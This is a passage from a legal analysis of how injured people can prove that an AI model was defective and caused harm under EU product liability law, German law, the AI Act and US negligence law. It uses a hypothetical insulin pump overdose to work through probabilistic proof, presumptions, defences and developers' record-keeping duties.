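If both the defect and the causal link are hard to prove, the claimant can ask the court to presume both. The reasoning of the German bill confirms that claimants may combine the two presumptions, which can help them a great deal. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the model was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the overdose. The chance that both are true is only 36%, but a court that considered each question separately would find each fact likely and presume both.

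### The insulin pump in numbers

Suppose that before disclosure the probability that a model error caused the overdose is 40%, with the remaining 60% divided among the pump, the agent's other software and the patient's settings. The logs then show that one of several replies the model gave that minute contained a figure ten times the right dose, but they do not show which reply the agent passed to the pump. The figure might have been harmless, such as the total insulin needed for the whole day.

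If logs like these would turn up in 90% of cases in which the model caused the overdose and in 10% of cases in which something else did, they are nine times as likely when the model was the cause. Before disclosure, the probability that the model caused the overdose was 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying those odds by nine gives 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

If "likely" means more than 50%, the patient could show that a model error was the likely cause at 86% but not at 40%. However, 86% falls short of the full conviction (above 90%) that German courts normally require. To raise the probability from 40% to 90%, the logs would have to be 13.5 times more likely if the model erred than if it did not. A German patient with this evidence would therefore win with the presumption and, if the judge followed the doctrine strictly, lose without it.

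The logs made this difference without any mechanistic explanation. But the result depends on the starting estimate. If the probability of a model error had been only 10% before disclosure, the same logs would have raised it to exactly 50%, which is not enough. An inspection that found no fault in the pump could therefore help the patient's case as much as better evidence about the model would.

### Would better disclosure or better tools close this route?

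The court considers the claimant's difficulties only after disclosure, so a developer can argue that its disclosure has removed them. If the court agrees, the patient must meet the ordinary standard. A German patient who had established a probability of 86% could then lose because of the developer's disclosure. The patient therefore benefits from stressing how opaque the model still is, while the developer has a reason to insist that outsiders can understand it.

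Good disclosure should not by itself rule out the presumption. In the pump case, the patient can learn from clear logs what the model wrote, but still cannot tell which reply reached the pump. The court should ask whether the claimant could prove the rest with reasonable effort. Cost seems relevant, because Article 10 mentions technical and scientific complexity only as examples of what can make proof difficult. If a claim is worth €20,000 and the expert analysis would cost €200,000, proof may be possible in theory but excessively difficult for the patient.

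Interpretability tools could eventually narrow the presumption. If a cheap and reliable tool could trace a wrong dose to its source inside the model, the use of machine learning would be a weaker sign of excessive difficulty. But the test concerns the claimant's difficulties, so a tool that only the developer's researchers can run would not help the patient. The patient's expert would need access to the model, enough computing power and a method that the court trusts.

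A tool that met those conditions would often make the presumption unnecessary. Suppose its result did not depend on the logs and was three times as likely if the model had erred as if it had not. That result would raise the odds of an error from 6:1 to 18:1, or about 95%, which could satisfy even a strict German judge. Claimants for whom the tool gives an ambiguous result could lose the presumption, because a court might decide that proof is no longer excessively difficult even though they still cannot prove how the model failed.

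### Proof without a known mechanism

Claimants who do not qualify for a presumption can still rely on circumstantial evidence. The Court of Justice accepted this in 2017 in case C-621/15. A Frenchman developed symptoms shortly after a course of hepatitis B injections, and doctors later diagnosed multiple sclerosis. He and his family sued the vaccine's manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out that the vaccine could cause the disease, so the French courts asked the Court of Justice whether the old product liability directive still allowed them to find a defect and a causal link.

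The Court of Justice answered that it did, if the evidence was "serious, specific and consistent". The evidence was the short time between the injections and the symptoms, the absence of the disease in his own and his family's medical history, and a significant number of reported cases after such vaccinations. The court reasoned that if only medical research could prove a causal link, many claims would be excessively difficult or impossible. But it also ruled out treating a fixed set of facts as automatic proof of causation. The judge has to weigh the evidence in each case, and the claimant keeps the burden of proof.

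The judgment interpreted Article 4 of the old directive, which Article 10(1) of the new one replaces, so it should remain a good guide to ordinary proof. Applied to AI, it suggests that a national court cannot require a mechanistic explanation as the only acceptable proof. The insulin patient could point to the time between the model's reply and the overdose, a pump that passed inspection, and similar errors reported by other users.

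This evidence could be stronger than the evidence about the vaccine, because an expert with access to the model can give it the same readings a thousand times, whereas nobody could vaccinate the same man again to see whether he fell ill. The judgment allows judges to be convinced without knowing the mechanism, but it does not lower the standard of proof, so a German judge would still have to be fully convinced.

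### Presumptions and *Annahmen* in German law

Germany implements Article 10 in § 20 of its new Product Liability Act. The Bundestag passed the act in October 2026, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

In its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) argued that the evidence rules in §§ 19 and 20 of the ministry's draft contradicted fundamental principles of German civil procedure. It also warned that companies would have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves. This warning is persuasive, because a company with poor records will find it harder to rebut a presumption.

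The government's bill treats the first four of the five rules as statutory presumptions (*Vermutungen*). It calls the fifth, on excessive difficulty, an *Annahme* (assumption), which the bill's reasoning classifies as a rule on the standard of proof. The claimant shows that a fact is likely instead of fully proving it, and the court then proceeds as if the fact were true.

The distinction could affect how much evidence the developer needs. German law requires the opponent of a statutory presumption to prove the opposite. If the rule only lowers the claimant's standard of proof, the developer should only have to show that a model error is no longer likely. In the pump example, the developer would then have to bring the probability of a model error down from 86% to 50%, which requires evidence that is six times as likely if something else caused the overdose as if a model error did. To prove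 the opposite, it would have to bring the probability down to about 10%, which requires evidence that is 54 times as likely.

The bill's reasoning does not settle which of these applies. It classifies the *Annahme* as a rule on the standard of proof, but elsewhere cites the provision on rebutting statutory presumptions as if it covered both groups. The Directive treats all five rules as presumptions the defendant may rebut, but does not specify how convincing the rebuttal must be. A German court may well have to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

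### When every user runs the same weights

A judgment about one copy of a product can also help people who own other copies. Under recital 30, a court should be able to find a product defective without establishing its actual defect if another product in the same production series has already been proven defective. This appears in the context of products with an especially high risk, such as life-sustaining medical devices. The idea comes from *Boston Scientific*, a 2015 Court of Justice judgment about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. It would be unreasonable to expect a patient to have a working pacemaker removed just to find out whether it has the same fault as others in the series.

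The argument for applying this to AI models seems even stronger. Pacemakers from one series may differ because of small variations in manufacturing, but all copies of a model version have exactly the same weights, so a court's finding that the version confuses insulin units too often would apply to every copy. Suppose 10,000 pumps each query the model four times a day and the error rate is 0.3%, as in the developer's evaluation. The model would make about 120 unit errors a day, and each injured user could cite the first judgment.

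But a model's safety depends on more than its weights. A version that is too unreliable to set insulin doses may be safe enough to draft letters, so proving that the pump is defective would not prove that every product using the model is. Even two insulin pumps that run the same weights could have different instructions, or only one could have software that blocks implausible doses. After an update, the new version may also no longer belong to the same series. Under Article 7, a court may not find the old version defective merely because the developer has released a better one.

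Recital 30 does not help a second patient prove causation either. Even a defective version usually gives the right units, so the patient would still need logs, or one of the presumptions, to establish that the defect caused their own overdose.

The first judgment could nevertheless be very expensive for a developer. Member states must publish final product liability judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database, where later claimants can find them. A settlement proves nothing about the series and does not appear in the database. A developer that expects to lose the first strong case therefore has good reason to settle it before an appeal court decides.

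## How a developer can use internal evidence to defend itself

A presumption can spare the claimant from investigating the model, but the developer then has to investigate it. Article 10(5) of the Directive lets defendants rebut every presumption, and most of the evidence for doing so is in the developer's own files. If a court presumes that a model caused an insulin overdose, a developer that kept no logs may lose even if the model worked correctly.

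The developer can try to prove that its model was not defective, or that the defect did not cause this injury. Under Article 13, a company owes the injured person the same amount even if a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. A developer that shows that the pump's alarm also failed must still compensate the patient in full if its defective model helped to cause the overdose. However, a court may reduce or reject the claim if the patient was also at fault, for example by negligently failing to install an update that would have prevented the overdose. The developer could use its update records to prove this.

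### Disproving the defect

Evaluations are the most direct evidence that a model is safe, but the developer's evaluation in the insulin pump case found 3 unit errors in 1,000 dialogues, which would help the patient's case. Publishing the error rate in advance would not have solved this problem, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The rebuttal a developer needs depends on why the court presumed a defect. If the developer withheld test results, the obvious rebuttal is to produce them, although under national procedural law the court may no longer have to consider them. If the developer broke a safety rule, it could try to show that the breach made no difference to safety. For example, if a rule required tests in five languages and the developer ran them in four, later tests might show that the model is just as accurate in the fifth.

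Once the claimant has proved that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, the developer has little left to argue. It would do better to contest that proof by showing that the pump malfunctioned, not the model.

### Disproving that the model caused the injury

If a patient sues over an overdose from a pump, the developer's best evidence is a log showing that the model replied with the right dose. If the pump's record shows ten times that dose, the error must have occurred after the model replied, and nobody has to explain how the model works. The patient may object that the developer's software produced the log. The log is much more convincing if another company's records contain the same message.

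Sometimes the other defendant holds the decisive log. If only one of the model's replies was ten times too high, the developer's log cannot show which reply reached the pump. The agent's log might show this, but the pump's maker holds it. Article 9 entitles a defendant to evidence from the claimant, not from another defendant, so the developer would have to rely on its contract with the maker or on national procedural law.

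If the log contains the model's input but not its reply, it helps to rerun the input on the same version of the model with the same settings. One correct answer proves little, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Even 1,000 correct answers leave some doubt, since a model that erred on this input 0.3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 1,000 right.

Whether this is enough depends on how often the other possible causes occur. Suppose the pump misreads one dose in 100,000. If the model errs on this input once in 1,000 attempts, it is 100 times as likely as the pump to have caused the overdose. To show with 95% confidence that the model errs less often than the pump, the developer would need about 300,000 replays without a single error. The replays could also weaken the developer's defense by reproducing the tenfold dose.

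Researchers could also switch off the suspected feature inside the model and replay the input. If the model still gives the tenfold dose, this suggests that the feature was not necessary for the error. Even if a court fully trusted this result, it would often be a poor defence, because the dose was dangerous whatever caused the model to give it.

An intervention is more useful when the claim depends on one particular flaw. For example, a second patient might rely on an earlier judgment that this version of the model confuses units. The developer could show that this flaw did not cause the second injury if the unit-confusing feature had no effect on the patient's dose and the model had responded correctly to a false glucose reading the patient had typed in.

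### The development-risk defence

Under the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), a company whose defective product caused an injury can avoid liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not make it possible to discover the defect. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. A small developer without interpretability researchers therefore has to meet the same standard as the best-equipped laboratory.

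The question is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, even if no one could have explained it. In the insulin pump case, an error that occurs in 0.3% of dialogues has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 test dialogues. The state of interpretability research is therefore irrelevant, because ordinary testing was enough to find the defect.

The defence is more plausible for defects with rare triggers. Suppose a model gives ten times the correct dose only when it receives data from one discontinued glucose monitor on 29 February. If this happens in one dialogue in ten million, a million random tests would miss it about 90% of the time, and testers would be unlikely to think of trying that combination. Interpretability research could make such a defect discoverable, because researchers who noticed a feature that mixes up units could search for inputs that activate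 it without knowing the trigger in advance.

Each advance of this kind narrows the defence for every developer. Suppose a model reaches the market in 2027, researchers publish a method in 2028 that would have exposed its flaw within a day, and the overdose happens in 2029. If the court considers what was discoverable in 2029, the developer loses the defence even if it never used the method.

Whether the court considers the state of knowledge in 2027 or 2029 depends on how long the developer controls the model. Under the Directive, control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control. The German bill refers to the state of knowledge when the product left the manufacturer's control or, if it never did, when the injury occurred. According to the bill's reasoning, manufacturers therefore have to follow scientific progress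 and fix defects that become discoverable later.

A developer would have only a weak argument that the word "or" in Article 11 lets it choose between the time of release and the period of control. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. Also, because knowledge normally grows, every defendant would choose the release date, which would make the reference to control pointless.

Article 11 gives the developer no time to make repairs. On a literal reading, a method published the day before the accident would defeat the defence. A court could soften this result by holding that a method is not accessible on the day it appears. A developer that sells weights to a hospital for use on offline computers may be better off, because its control arguably ends once it can no longer supply updates.

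The meaning of "accessible" will also matter if a laboratory keeps an interpretability method secret. Its competitors can plausibly say that the method was not accessible to them, but the laboratory can hardly say so. The parties may also disagree about what a published method could do. A method that works on small models may fail on the largest ones, and flagging 50,000 suspicious features arguably does not amount to discovering the dangerous one. The developer would need interpretability experts to argue this, even if the patient could otherwise win without them.

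A developer may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but internal evidence is much better at defeating this defence than at establishing it. Records of careful tests that found nothing show what one company tried, which may be far less than what was possible with the most advanced science. But if an employee identified the defect before the accident, it was clearly discoverable.

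Wagner reports that in 40 years of practice no manufacturer is known to have succeeded with the German version of the defence. One reason is that Germany's Federal Court of Justice does not allow it for manufacturing defects, where an item differs from its design. Another is that courts judge a product by the safety standards in force at its release, so better safety technology that appears later does not make the product defective, and its manufacturer doesn't need the defence.

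These reasons do not fully apply to AI models. A flaw in a model's weights is the same in every copy, so it resembles a design defect, for which German courts do allow the defence. If the developer still controls the model, the court judges its safety by the standards at the time of the injury. AI developers may therefore be able to invoke the defence more often than other manufacturers did. They will probably still lose most of the time, because they have to prove that nobody could have found the defect, and the science of finding defects keeps improving up to the time of the injury.

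### Countries that exclude the defence

Article 18 lets member states deny companies the development-risk defence. A state that already does so can continue if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can introduce a new exclusion only for specific categories of products, and the exclusion must be proportionate and serve the public interest. The state must also notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

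Germany is keeping an existing exclusion for approved products that contain genetically modified organisms. The bill's rationale is that genetic engineering may cause harm nobody could foresee during development, and that the people injured should still be compensated. That argument applies about as well to opaque AI models.

Wagner nevertheless opposes further exclusions. He thinks singling out particular products is hard to justify, and the Directive does not let a state newly abolish the defence for all of them. His point about equal treatment is reasonable, but a state wanting to exclude the defence for AI medical devices could cite public health, which recital 59 recognizes as a public interest. Its courts would then no longer need to ask what interpretability research could have revealed about those devices.

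The United Kingdom, where the Directive does not apply, is also reviewing its law. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened in October 2026, provisionally proposes to keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. According to the law firm Freshfields, the commission's terms of reference include whether to amend the British version of the development-risk defence because companies can update much of their software over time.

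### When the defect appeared after release

Article 11(1)(c) protects a company if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence looks easier to prove than the development-risk defence because the company only has to show a probability. A developer could try to prove it by comparing evaluations from the release date with tests of the current version.

This comparison will not help with most AI models. Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect results from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates. If an update in May introduces unit errors, the developer is liable for an overdose in June even if it can prove that the April version did not make them. Records that trace the errors to the May update would only confirm that the developer introduced them.

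A developer can also lose the defence by leaving the model unchanged, if the defect results from a lack of updates needed to maintain safety. Suppose the manufacturer of a glucose monitor changes the monitor's data format and the old model starts to misread the figures. The developer could point out that, under recital 51, the Directive creates no duty to supply updates, and that the recital is mainly about cybersecurity. But Article 11 refers to safety in general, so a court could still hold the developer liable. Recital 51 exempts the developer if the product's owner fails to install an update, but this rarely helps when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer installs the updates itself.

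The defence can still work if someone changes the model outside the developer's control. For example, a clinic might buy a model's weights and retrain them on its own records without the developer's agreement. If the retrained model confuses units, the developer could use a saved copy of the original to show that it did not have this error. The defence would be harder for a developer that sells retraining as a service, because it has presumably agreed to the changes.

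### The insulin pump with two defendants

Suppose the patient sues both the pump's maker and the model's developer. Proving that the model failed would not help the maker against the patient, because the maker is liable for the whole system it sold. It would have to show that the system was safe or did not cause the overdose, for instance with records that the patient had overridden the agent and entered the dose by hand. The development-risk defence would probably fail, since the maker could have found the unit errors by running 1,000 test dialogues itself.

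As the manufacturer of a component, the developer has an additional defence under Article 11(1)(f). It is not liable if the pump's defect is attributable to the pump's design or to instructions that the pump's maker gave the developer. The developer could argue that the pump should have had a limit on doses. This argument would be stronger if the logs showed that the maker's software had sent glucose readings without units. The maker's standing prompt, which its software adds to every request, is part of the pump's design even if it is not an instruction to the developer. An email from the maker asking the developer to disable the model's clarifying questions would be an instruction to the developer.

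The patient could reply that the model is defective by itself if it gives ten times the right dose after receiving complete, correctly labelled readings, and that a dose limit would only have caught its mistake. The Directive does not specify what happens when the component and the product's design both contribute to the defect. The developer's position seems weak if it advertised the model for insulin dosing. Its position is better if it prohibited medical use and had sent the maker its evaluation, because the maker then knew about the errors and built the model into the product anyway.

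The internal note harms the developer and helps the pump's maker. It traces the unit errors to a feature inside the model, which makes it harder for the developer to blame the pump's design. If the note predates the overdose, it also rules out the development-risk defence. The maker cannot use the note to defeat the patient's claim but can use it afterwards to recover money from the developer. Under the German bill, each company's share depends largely on how far it caused the damage.

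If the researchers had instead found that the feature becomes active only when a reading has no unit, the developer could use their note to argue that the maker's software was responsible.

The maker may also have waived its right to recover money from the developer. Article 12 recognizes such waivers when the developer is a small software company. The German government regards this as only a clarification, since companies are free to agree on such waivers anyway, which suggests that a large AI developer could demand one too. With a waiver in place, the note would not help the maker recover money from the developer, but the patient could still use it against the developer.

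## The records that AI law requires developers to keep

Disclosure orders and a developer's defence both depend largely on records that already exist. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires companies to create some of these records. Its strictest record-keeping rules apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI for robot-assisted surgery as examples. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which other companies use to build their own systems.

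### Logs and documents for high-risk systems

The agent in the insulin pump would probably count as high-risk. AI in a medical device is high-risk if it is a safety component and the device needs an independent assessment before sale. A part is a safety component if its failure endangers people's health, as the failure of an agent that sets insulin doses would. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name, which here is the pump's maker rather than the model's developer.

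Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help the provider and professional users notice risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists required contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

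Without such a list for medical devices, the pump's maker could argue, on a poor reading of Article 12, that it only has to log alarms and error messages. That log would miss the most serious risk, because a model that gives a tenfold dose in the usual format triggers no error message. Most logs contain more. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* says typical ones cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but argues that even these are insufficient where people and AI share the work. For example, a typical log might show the model's dose but not whether the patient had dismissed a warning about it.

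Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Professional users such as hospitals must also keep logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP. A patient who uses the pump at home does not have to keep logs.

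Six months is short compared with the three years that the Directive normally gives an injured person to sue. If the pump's maker deleted the logs after six months and the patient sued a year later, the court would have no logs to order the maker to disclose. The patient could argue that six months is not an appropriate period for a device that can kill its user, but that argument would not recover the logs.

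The provider must write technical documentation under Article 11 and keep it much longer. Article 18 requires the provider to make it available to national authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market. Under Annex IV, the documentation must cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, foreseeable unintended outcomes, the expected accuracy and later changes to the system. It must also contain all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Small companies may use a simplified form.

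This list could help claimants describe the evidence they want under Article 9 of the Directive. The patient can ask for the signed test reports that Annex IV requires, even without knowing which tests the maker ran. If the maker says it has none, it admits that it broke the law.

The model's developer has fewer duties here. Article 25 requires it to agree in writing with the pump's maker on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply with the AI Act. The agreement could give the maker access to some of the developer's records, which would help a patient who sues only the maker. It probably would not cover the developer's logs from one particular night.

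The duty is stricter if the developer supplied a finished AI system, such as a chatbot, and the maker turned it into a dosing agent. The developer must inform the maker about "known limitations and failure modes". The unit errors in its evaluation clearly qualify, but the developer could probably report them without sharing its note about the feature behind them. The duty does not apply if the developer clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

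### When these duties start

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Directive starts to apply in December 2026, so for almost 20 months a patient will be able to sue under it over a pump that the AI Act does not yet require to keep logs.

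The gap will last longer for some products. If the maker sells the first pump of a given model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Replacing the language model that calculates the doses would probably be a significant change, while correcting a spelling mistake on the display would not.

Other product laws may also replace parts of the AI Act. The amending regulation lets the Commission limit the logging and documentation duties where another law, such as the one on medical devices, protects people at least as well. It also exempts most machinery from the AI Act's main rules and requires the Commission to add equivalent rules to machinery law by August 2028. The street-cleaning robot that hit a stroller would probably have to keep logs under those rules.

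### Documentation and safety reports for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models have covered new models since 2 August 2025. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the 2026 changes did not postpone them. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

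Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Annex XI lists what the documentation must include, such as the model's architecture, training methods, data and main design choices. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation. Companies that build on the model receive different information.

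Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) gives biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. Developers of these models must evaluate them, document attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Their documentation must include the evaluation results.

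Under the European Commission's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, which describes one way to comply, developers keep the documentation for each version of a model for ten years after release. In the pump case, the patient needs the documentation for the version that was running that night rather than a later one.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It sets out two main documents. One is a safety framework, which describes how the developer assesses and reduces risks in general. The other is a Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why the developer considers the risks of a particular model acceptable. The report includes the results of the relevant evaluations, a description of how the developer ran them, and at least five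 randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

The framework must also identify who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes the people who own a risk from those who monitor it, oversee it or check that the process works. A claimant who has to prove fault could use this information to decide whose emails and testimony to request.

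After a serious incident, the developer has to analyse the cause. Under the Code, this analysis describes the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. Samwald and colleagues say developers should keep records in advance because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of the incident.

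### Whether any of these rules requires a mechanistic explanation

These laws require records of how a company designed, trained and tested a system and of how the system behaved, but none requires an account of which internal parts produced an output. A developer can write a complete incident report for the overdose by giving the glucose reading, the tenfold dose and the missing dose limit.

The best argument to the contrary is that Annex IV and Annex XI both require a description of "the relevance of the different parameters". In machine learning, a model's parameters normally include its weights, and Annex XI uses the word in this sense when it requires developers to state the number of parameters. Read literally, the phrase could require developers to explain what the weights do.

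That reading is hard to accept. The phrase appears among the design specifications, next to what the system is designed to optimise for, and nobody designs the individual weights of a large model. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. If the AI Act required that understanding, almost no company could lawfully sell a large model in Europe. The European Commission acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision.

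Annex IV also requires measures that help professional users interpret a system's output. A maker could satisfy this with a confidence score or a warning about unusual doses, neither of which explains how the system produced the output.

Interpretability could still become compulsory indirectly, because Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. If searching a model's internals for dangerous features became a standard test, these developers would have to do it and record the results. But the records would describe the model's general risks rather than the cause of a particular patient's overdose.

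The AI Office can also order some companies to provide explanations of their AI systems and retain relevant data. This new power covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not medical devices. It is doubtful whether "explanations" includes the results of research nobody has done, and similarly doubtful whether a court can order new experiments under Article 9 of the Directive.

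### Which breaches can help prove a defect

The Directive does not list which duties in the AI Act are mandatory safety rules, whose breach leads a court to presume a defect.

The case for applying the presumption is strongest for Article 12, because the article concerns a capability of the product itself and recital 46 of the Directive gives missing logging as an example. Once the article applies to medical devices, a patient whose new pump has no logging function should be able to rely on the presumption.

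It is much less clear that a breach of Article 19 qualifies. If the maker deletes the logs after two months, it breaks the law, but the pump still had the means to record them. Recital 46 refers only to products that lack those means.

Missing documentation is also a weak basis for the presumption, because a pump can be safe even if its paperwork is incomplete. The records the maker did keep are more useful, as evidence of a breach of Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Suppose the maker's file gives an expected accuracy of 99.99%, but a signed test report shows unit errors in 3 of 1,000 dialogues, an accuracy of 99.7%. The patient could use these figures to argue that the pump failed to meet a safety requirement.

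The same objection applies to the duty to write documentation for general-purpose models under Article 53. Article 55 is a better candidate because it requires developers to reduce risks. But it would probably not help the insulin patient, since confusing units is not a risk specific to the most capable models. Someone injured when a model helped criminals shut down a hospital would have a better case, because large-scale cyberattacks are among the risks that Article 55 addresses. The developer could reply that Article 55 regulates the developer's conduct, not the safety of the product. Courts have not decided this question, but the developer has a serious argument because, as worded, the presumption applies only when the product itself breaks the rule.

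The Code of Practice does not qualify, because it is voluntary. Following it is not a complete defence either, as Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. The amending regulation describes such codes as having limited legal effect. The Code may have more influence on negligence claims. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter could shape global expectations as a minimum standard of practice.

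### California, New York and OpenAI's safety cases

American state laws require fewer records and focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

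Neither law requires logs of individual conversations or a mechanistic explanation, and a developer would not normally have to report a single insulin overdose under either. However, if a developer removes passages from a document it publishes under SB 53, it must describe and justify the omission and keep the full text for five years. A claimant can therefore see that a fuller version exists and request it. The European and Californian documents may overlap considerably. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample written for an imaginary developer, draws on both the Code and SB 53.

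Some developers create records that no law requires. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

A safety case may reveal more in court than test results alone, because the developer has to explain why it thinks the evidence is sufficient. If a safety case assumed that another company's software would catch wrong doses, the patient could ask whether anyone had checked that it did. The safety case could also contain interpretability findings, if the developer relied on them to argue that the model was safe. But a company that writes safety cases voluntarily can decide how much detail to include.

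### Who can see the records

| Record | Who can see it without a lawsuit | Whether a claimant can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system | The provider, professional users and authorities | Yes, from a defendant that still has them |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | National authorities | Yes, from the provider, with protection for trade secrets |
| Documentation of a general-purpose model | The AI Office and national authorities; companies that build on the model see part of it | Yes, if the developer is a defendant; otherwise perhaps the part that another defendant holds |
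| Model Reports and incident reports under the Code | Mainly the AI Office | Yes, if the developer is a defendant and they are relevant |
| Frameworks and model reports under state law | The public | Yes, without a lawsuit, except for omitted passages |
| Incident reports under state law | State authorities | Not from California through a public records request; possibly from the developer through discovery |
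| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI and anyone it chooses to show them to | Possibly, through a disclosure order or discovery |

A European claimant will generally have to get these records from the defendant, because the authorities must keep what they receive confidential. Under the amending regulation, the AI Office may use information from its investigations of AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. An injured person can complain to the AI Office about systems it supervises, but complaining does not give them access to its files.

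The authorities' duty of confidentiality does not protect the developer's own copies of its incident reports. EU law on cartel damages prevents courts from ordering disclosure of a company's confession to a competition authority, but Article 9 of the Directive has no such exception for incident reports. Samwald and colleagues write that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A developer can therefore deny that its report concedes fault, but the patient can still use the facts in it.

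When the AI Office finds that an AI system under its supervision broke the rules, it must publish its decision, including the company's name and the main findings. Someone injured by a developer's own chatbot could use such a decision to show that a claim is plausible and to identify which documents to request. The insulin patient could not count on having such a decision, because national authorities supervise AI in medical devices.

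## Proving fault under negligence law in the United States and Europe

American patients suing in American courts cannot rely on the Directive, and in Europe it does not compensate companies whose networks an AI agent damages. These claimants often have to prove fault. Their best evidence is usually what the developer's staff wrote and measured before the accident, because courts judge conduct by what people knew or should have known. A mechanistic explanation can help on a few points, mainly by showing that a cheap repair was available or by connecting a careless decision to a particular output.

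### Duty, foreseeability and custom

Suppose the insulin patient lives in the United States and sues the model's developer for negligence. The patient must first show that the developer owed a duty of care, which is usually easy for physical injuries but much harder for purely financial losses. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a developer that carelessly fails to test whether its model tends to defraud people. Under orthodox doctrine, the victims have no negligence claim against the developer.

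Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposes a new duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. There is some precedent in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded a third party. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this employee was a special risk. If courts extended that reasoning to AI, a developer's own tests for deception could help establish both the duty and its breach.

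The harm must also have been foreseeable. Courts generally ask only whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm, so it usually does not matter that nobody could have predicted that the model would give this patient a tenfold dose on that night. The insulin patient's overdose was foreseeable because the evaluation had recorded unit errors, and a unit error in an insulin dose can obviously cause an overdose. A developer that never ran the evaluation can still be liable if a reasonable developer would have run it.

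In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care but points out that it does not determine how to divide fault among a user, a developer and others. Yao also cites California's AB 316, which prevents a developer from avoiding this question by arguing that the AI system caused the harm autonomously.

Industry custom helps show what reasonable care required, but it isn't decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug companies supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting available devices. A developer that tests as little as its competitors can therefore still be negligent. Evidence of custom comes largely from other companies, for instance their published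 safety frameworks. If the leading laboratories routinely searched their models for dangerous features before release, a claimant could argue that reasonable care required such a search.

### The Hand formula and the insulin pump

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor while its attendant was away. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. When a precaution would prevent only part of the harm, B is compared with the part it would prevent.

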